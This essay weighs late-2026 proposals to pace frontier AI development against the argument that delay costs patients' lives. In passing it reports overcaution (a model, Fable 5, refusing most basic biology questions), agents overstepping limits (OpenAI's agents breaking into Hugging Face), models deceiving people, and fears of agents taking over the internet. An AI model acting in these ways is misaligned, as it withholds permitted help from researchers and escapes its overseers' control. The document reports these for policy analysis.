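The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, speaks about AI's risks more than most national leaders do, but he has also told the Security Council that it could bring breakthroughs in medical research. On 23 November 2026 he called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI's risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He has also asked for money to help poorer countries use AI. People in those countries would share the harm from a global catastrophe but might wait many years for new medicines, a problem most American statements leave out. Guterres cannot require governments to agree to a framework or provide the money.

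In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on protecting the human person in the age of AI. In a November 2025 message to a conference on AI and medicine, he had said that technology should support, not replace, the relationship between patients and the people who care for them. Using AI to find a cure would not necessarily threaten that relationship, but letting it take over a doctor's decisions might.

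In October 2026 the Pope told a group of AI scientists that decisions about life and freedom must stay under human oversight, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). He added that many of the right ethical principles are already known and that the world now needs institutions to apply them. He did not say how much medical progress people should give up for this oversight. Drug regulators make that trade-off when they delay a promising medicine to check whether it is safe, but no institution has the authority to do the same for frontier AI on behalf of everyone it could harm.

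## Proposals to slow frontier AI and the objection that delay costs lives

A drug regulator can make a company wait until it has shown that a medicine is safe. Between July and December 2026, AI researchers, company heads and senators proposed ways to make frontier AI companies wait too, or to help them agree to wait together. Opponents replied that patients would die during the delay. This objection is much stronger against some proposals than others, because the proposals restrict different things and a few don't impose any restrictions.

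### The employees' letter

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people have signed. Its signers include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. They wrote that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. Because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, the signers asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to slow automated AI research deliberately.

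The letter's signers want governments to have the means to slow AI down, presumably including a way to check that rivals are keeping an agreement, but someone would still have to decide to use those means. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, mentioned curing diseases among AI's benefits and argued that people could have those benefits and manage the risks if they built the tools in time. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

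Altman also became more open to slowing AI development that month, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him saying on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to protect itself.

### Amodei's two essays

On 12 September Amodei proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would get employee-like access to each frontier company. This comes first because nobody could verify the other promises without it. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress. They would need government help, since some agreements between competitors are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

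Amodei wrote that the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Today's models can deceive people and attack computers, so engineers can study these faults directly. He thought one or two extra years of this work could greatly reduce the risk. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents with the same faults as OpenAI's could take over the entire internet.

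In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei outlined a law with five parts. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, allow tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors, and pace frontier development more generally. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. The government could also block training that was too risky. Amodei still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

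### Altman and Brockman's capability limits

On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could go past a limit once it had shown that its safeguards were adequate, and the companies would then set a new one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

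Such limits require a measurement that rivals accept. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. Companies can calculate it with little computing power and in the same way for every model.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. That training can make a model much better at acting in the world without making it better at predicting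 text. Perplexity would also be a poor measure of a model's abilities in biology. A company could stay under the limit and still build a model that designs dangerous or useful proteins.

### Warner's bill and Cruz's objection

On 29 September Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass an AI safety bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can stop. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes the main provisions. An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to:

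- give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release;
- put safety plans in place;
- report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security is in imminent danger.

Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected that the bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the growing number of different state laws. He described AI as an economic and ideological race with China and warned against legislating hastily.

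None of these objections was about medicine. Cruz also said he shared some of the concerns about safety and was working on a bill about catastrophic risk with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Two weeks earlier, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) had described a draft by Senate negotiators that went further than the access rule in Warner's bill. The draft would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

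### The White House accord

Trump chose a voluntary approach. On the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, the president had lunch with Amodei, Huang, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and other executives. The White House then released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Trump and the executives had signed. Its central principle, quoted by Roll Call, is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The signers added that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Trump answered "Because they're outstanding people" when a reporter asked why people should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves.

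Amodei says that an agreement, apparently the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators. If companies follow it, outsiders could learn more about how those companies train models. But the accord sets no waiting period and no penalty for a company that breaks its promise.

According to the White House, Trump also signed an order that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". This could make the dispute harder to follow. In the argument over pacing, superintelligence means only AI far beyond human ability, but the new term also covers a program that looks for tumours in X-rays. A proposal to ban superintelligence might therefore sound like a proposal to take that program away from hospitals.

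### Who says that slower AI would delay medicines

In September, the best-known opponents of pacing mostly gave reasons other than lives lost to delay. Trump stressed competition with China, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, accused the companies of wanting a cartel. Primack and Rychlewski attributed the claim about life-saving medicines only to "AI advocates".

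Amodei made part of the argument when he proposed pacing. "Not building the technology deprives humanity of benefits," he wrote, although he used this against stopping AI, not against slowing it. Newton made the full objection in November, asking why patients should wait because of speculation. Later that month, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong put it most starkly. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) reverses the title of a well-known book on the danger of superintelligence, arguing that "if no one builds it, everyone dies", since everyone alive today will die of something unless much better technology prevents it.

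The argument has four steps:

1. AI more capable than today's would help people find, test or deliver treatments sooner.
2. A slowdown would make that AI arrive later.
3. The treatments would then reach patients later, and some patients would die waiting.
4. The slowdown would not prevent enough harm to make up for those deaths.

The first step, which is about future models, is plausible, although Newton's evidence that AI already helps physicians does not establish it. Even a modest improvement in choosing drug candidates would be valuable, and a model that could find the causes of Alzheimer's disease would be more valuable. Whether the second and third steps hold depends on the details of each measure.

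### How long each measure would make patients wait

Amodei's speed limit would not delay the first much stronger model that a company builds. As he describes it, the company would have to wait before using that model to build another, but it could give the model to scientists in the meantime. Later models would be delayed, and the delays would add up. After four waits of 90 days, a model could be almost a year late.

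Under Warner's bill, the 45 days fall before release, so scientists could get each model, even the first, up to 45 days late. The delays would not accumulate, because the company could work on the next model while the board examined the current one. If the company gave the board access during its own final tests, the rule might cause no delay.

| Measure | Delay to the first much stronger model | Delay to the model four generations later |
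|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | None | None, unless governments use the tools |
| Embedded evaluators | None required | None required |
| White House accord | None required | None required |
| Warner's access rule | Up to 45 days | Up to 45 days |
| Amodei's wait, at 90 days | None | Up to 360 days |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Until safeguards are adequate, if the model exceeds a limit | The same, possibly several times |

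A single 90-day wait is about 2 per cent of a 12-year drug programme, and it would not affect drugs already in trials, such as rentosertib, which is in Phase III. A year's delay to the models used to choose new drug targets is more serious. If preventing half the world's deaths eventually depended on those models, but treatments reached patients only a fifth of a year later, the delay would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.07 percentage points to break even.

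The wait matters most when AI is improving fastest. Suppose a company needs nine months to build each much stronger model. The fifth model would arrive after 45 months without waits and after 57 with four three-month waits, about a quarter longer. If AI became so good at AI research that each model took only one month, the same waits would delay the fifth model from 5 months to 17, more than tripling the development time. The rule is meant to prevent this kind of runaway progress, but Amodei's hope for rapid cures also depends on powerful AI arriving soon. If it arrived in 2029 instead of 2028, a new drug that needed seven and a half years would probably miss his deadline of November 2036.

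People and older models could keep working on the next model during a wait, so the real delay might be shorter. Governments could also make up the time by approving drugs faster. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei called for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research in a June essay. He also asked for faster drug approvals in that essay. Cutting trials and review to five years would save patients twice as much time as four of his waits might cost them.

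Some uses of AI need no clinical trial of a new drug, so a delay in release affects patients more directly. Suppose a new model helped doctors avoid 1,000 fatal mistakes a year as soon as they began using it. Releasing it 45 days later would result in about 120 more deaths. This is the kind of case Newton has in mind, and it is a stronger objection to Warner's rule than to Amodei's. However, hospitals rarely adopt a new model on the day of its release, and a model that misleads doctors could kill people, which is a reason to test it first.

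Altman and Brockman's limits are the hardest to assess, because they set no maximum delay. If engineers could show within a month that their safeguards worked, the delay would do little harm to medicine. If nobody knew how to show this, general models could stay at the limit for years. Scientists could still use models below it, and companies could keep improving specialised biological models, but research that needed a much more capable general model would have to wait.

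### Limiting AI research without limiting medical research

Amodei's speed limit would restrict AI building AI, not who may use a finished model. A cancer researcher could keep using a model even if the company that built it were forbidden to let it design its successor. The clearest recent harm to biologists came from a restriction on users, when Anthropic's Fable 5 refused most basic questions about biology. The speed limit would not require such refusals.

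Lawmakers would still have to define this distinction carefully. An AI agent might write code to train a small model that predicts whether a drug will damage the liver. That is AI building AI in the ordinary sense, but it creates little risk of runaway self-improvement because the new model cannot do AI research. A law could exempt such work by applying only to frontier model development, but it would then need a definition that companies could not evade by calling a general model a scientific one.

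Warner's access rule has the opposite weakness. By itself, it would not stop a company from using an unreleased model to build the next one during the 45 days, or from avoiding the rule entirely by keeping the model private. The board's technical standards might also cover internal use, depending on how officials wrote them. A government mostly worried about recursive self-improvement would therefore want rules on internal use, while one mostly worried about biological misuse would care more about what the public could do with the model after release.

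### How pacing could protect medical progress

Some supporters of fast progress want pacing because they fear that an accident would cause a longer delay. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, adapts a military saying: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." OpenAI's experience gives the idea some support, since the company had to pause part of its model training after the Hugging Face incident.

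A single death in a clinical trial can delay treatments for people who had nothing to do with the trial. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Regulators halted the university's gene therapy trials, and investors and researchers became much more cautious. The FDA did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017. The accident was only one reason for the delay, because the early techniques also worked poorly.

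Politicians would probably react quickly to an AI disaster. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, told reporters that if a catastrophic event happened before the November election, the Senate should return to Washington to deal with it. Any laws Congress wrote after a disaster might well be broader than the ones it rejected in September, and might restrict medical uses unrelated to the disaster. Garekar thought significant AI safety legislation was unlikely before a major incident. If so, strict rules would most likely come in response to one.

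Whether slowing development saves time overall depends on how likely such a backlash is. Suppose an accident would lead to a five-year ban on new frontier models. A one-year delay would save as much time as it took if it lowered the chance of the ban by 20 percentage points, and a single 90-day delay would need to lower it by about 5 points. Those are large reductions. The risk of backlash is therefore a good reason for a short delay or better testing, but a weaker reason for a long slowdown. The case for a long slowdown would have to rely on the harm that an accident itself could do.

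### The case for a longer pause

Other critics think Amodei wants to slow down far too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the November essay a step in the right direction but disputes its suggestion that good choices can make the risks very small. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which studies how AI might develop. He thinks nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system, even with AI's help on the research. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the United States' lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

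Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate a slowdown. If China proved determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. His plan is more coherent than a permanent halt in one country, but the delay would do serious harm if the research would otherwise have produced cures. By the break-even figures, a pause that delayed cures by a full five years would need to lower the risk of catastrophe by about 1.8 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 20 per cent could easily believe that, but a reduction that large is impossible if the risk is only 1 per cent.

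In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) argues that the stakes of regulating AI too much are "minuscule" next to those of regulating it too little. She also thinks a society that stopped developing AI would be unlikely to go an extremely long time without restarting, because people are unlikely to forget about something so useful. This addresses the fear of losing AI's benefits permanently, but for a patient with two years to live, a temporary stop may be as bad as a permanent one. Calling the stakes "minuscule" also seems too dismissive of millions of possible deaths.

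The LessWrong writer wolajacy thinks restarting AI progress after a pause would be hard. On this account, AI advances because chips gradually improve and investors keep spending more. Investors are easily frightened, so a pause would probably end the spending and leave only the slower improvement in chips. Disappointed funders also withdrew from AI in the 1970s and 1980s, and research slowed for years. But companies now earn large revenues from existing models, and a pause would not take those away. A predictable wait of 90 days might also worry investors less than the possibility of a sudden ban after an accident. A pause with no clear end is the most likely to drive investors away, and Lifland's plan is closer to that than Amodei's.

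### China

American opponents of pacing fear that China would use the time to catch up. The Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) says that cooperating with China on a global slowdown would mean giving up the American lead. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) reports that China has called the idea a "Cold War tactic". Each side can see pacing as favoring the other, which would make an agreement difficult even if both would benefit.

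Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the controls that deny it advanced chips. The controls would preserve more of the American lead, leaving more time to slow down safely, but they also give China a reason to distrust the offer. Some cooperation has begun, and Amodei praises the White House for taking steps in September towards a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents. It might keep an accident from turning into a military crisis, though it would not slow either country's research.

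The objection that a pause would let China take the lead is mainly about power. If Chinese companies overtook American ones that had paused, AI development would continue and might still produce medicines for Americans. This objection therefore partly weakens the medical one. The more easily China could replace American progress, the fewer cures the world would lose to a slowdown in the United States alone, and the less that slowdown would improve safety.

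### Regulatory capture and enforcement

In a post quoted by the Washington Free Beacon, Sacks told companies that wanted to slow down to do so without a cartel or a system of government approval. He argued that they already face lawsuits if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, and that making AI more reliable is "simply good business" because customers avoid unpredictable models. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), he later described Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", the economists' term for companies shaping regulation to protect themselves from competitors.

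Sacks is right that the market punishes some failures. This pressure works best when a model annoys paying customers, and worst when the harm falls on strangers or exceeds what the company could pay. A court cannot make a company compensate the victims of a worldwide catastrophe. A company that followed advice to slow down alone could also lose customers and staff to less careful rivals.

The suspicion of regulatory capture is more plausible for some rules than for others. A long approval process would favour companies with many lawyers, but a limit on the most capable models would restrict the leading companies first and could let their rivals catch up. Neither Warner's access rule nor Amodei's speed limit is aimed at small biology companies, so a start-up that used a frontier model to design drugs would have little new paperwork. Lawmakers could reduce the suspicion further by having independent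 officials, rather than the companies, set the thresholds.

Enforcement may be a bigger problem. To check that a company had waited 90 days, an inspector would have to know which models it has, when each became "much stronger" than the last, and whether any of them has written code or chosen experiments for its successor. Evaluators embedded in the company could see much of this, provided the company could not remove them for reporting what they found. Schatz doubted that companies preparing for some of the largest share sales in history would voluntarily choose caution over profit. Roll Call reports that the Republican Josh Hawley also wants mandatory testing before release, so binding rules have some support in both parties.

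### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

None of the proposed limits on frontier AI had become American law by early December 2026. On 1 October, Belmore (2026) reported that Warner would keep pushing the AI safety bill, in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. Six days later, Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on Cruz's committee, published principles that included a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

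| Proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Employees' letter | A request to the US government, with 1,386 signers |
| Embedded evaluators | Under way at Anthropic and OpenAI, voluntarily |
| Amodei's law | An outline of principles, with some first steps at Anthropic |
| Warner's bill | Blocked on 29 September; lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it |
| Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar's bill | Still in negotiation when Cruz described it in September |
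| White House accord | Signed and voluntary |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | A proposal, with no agreed measure of capability |
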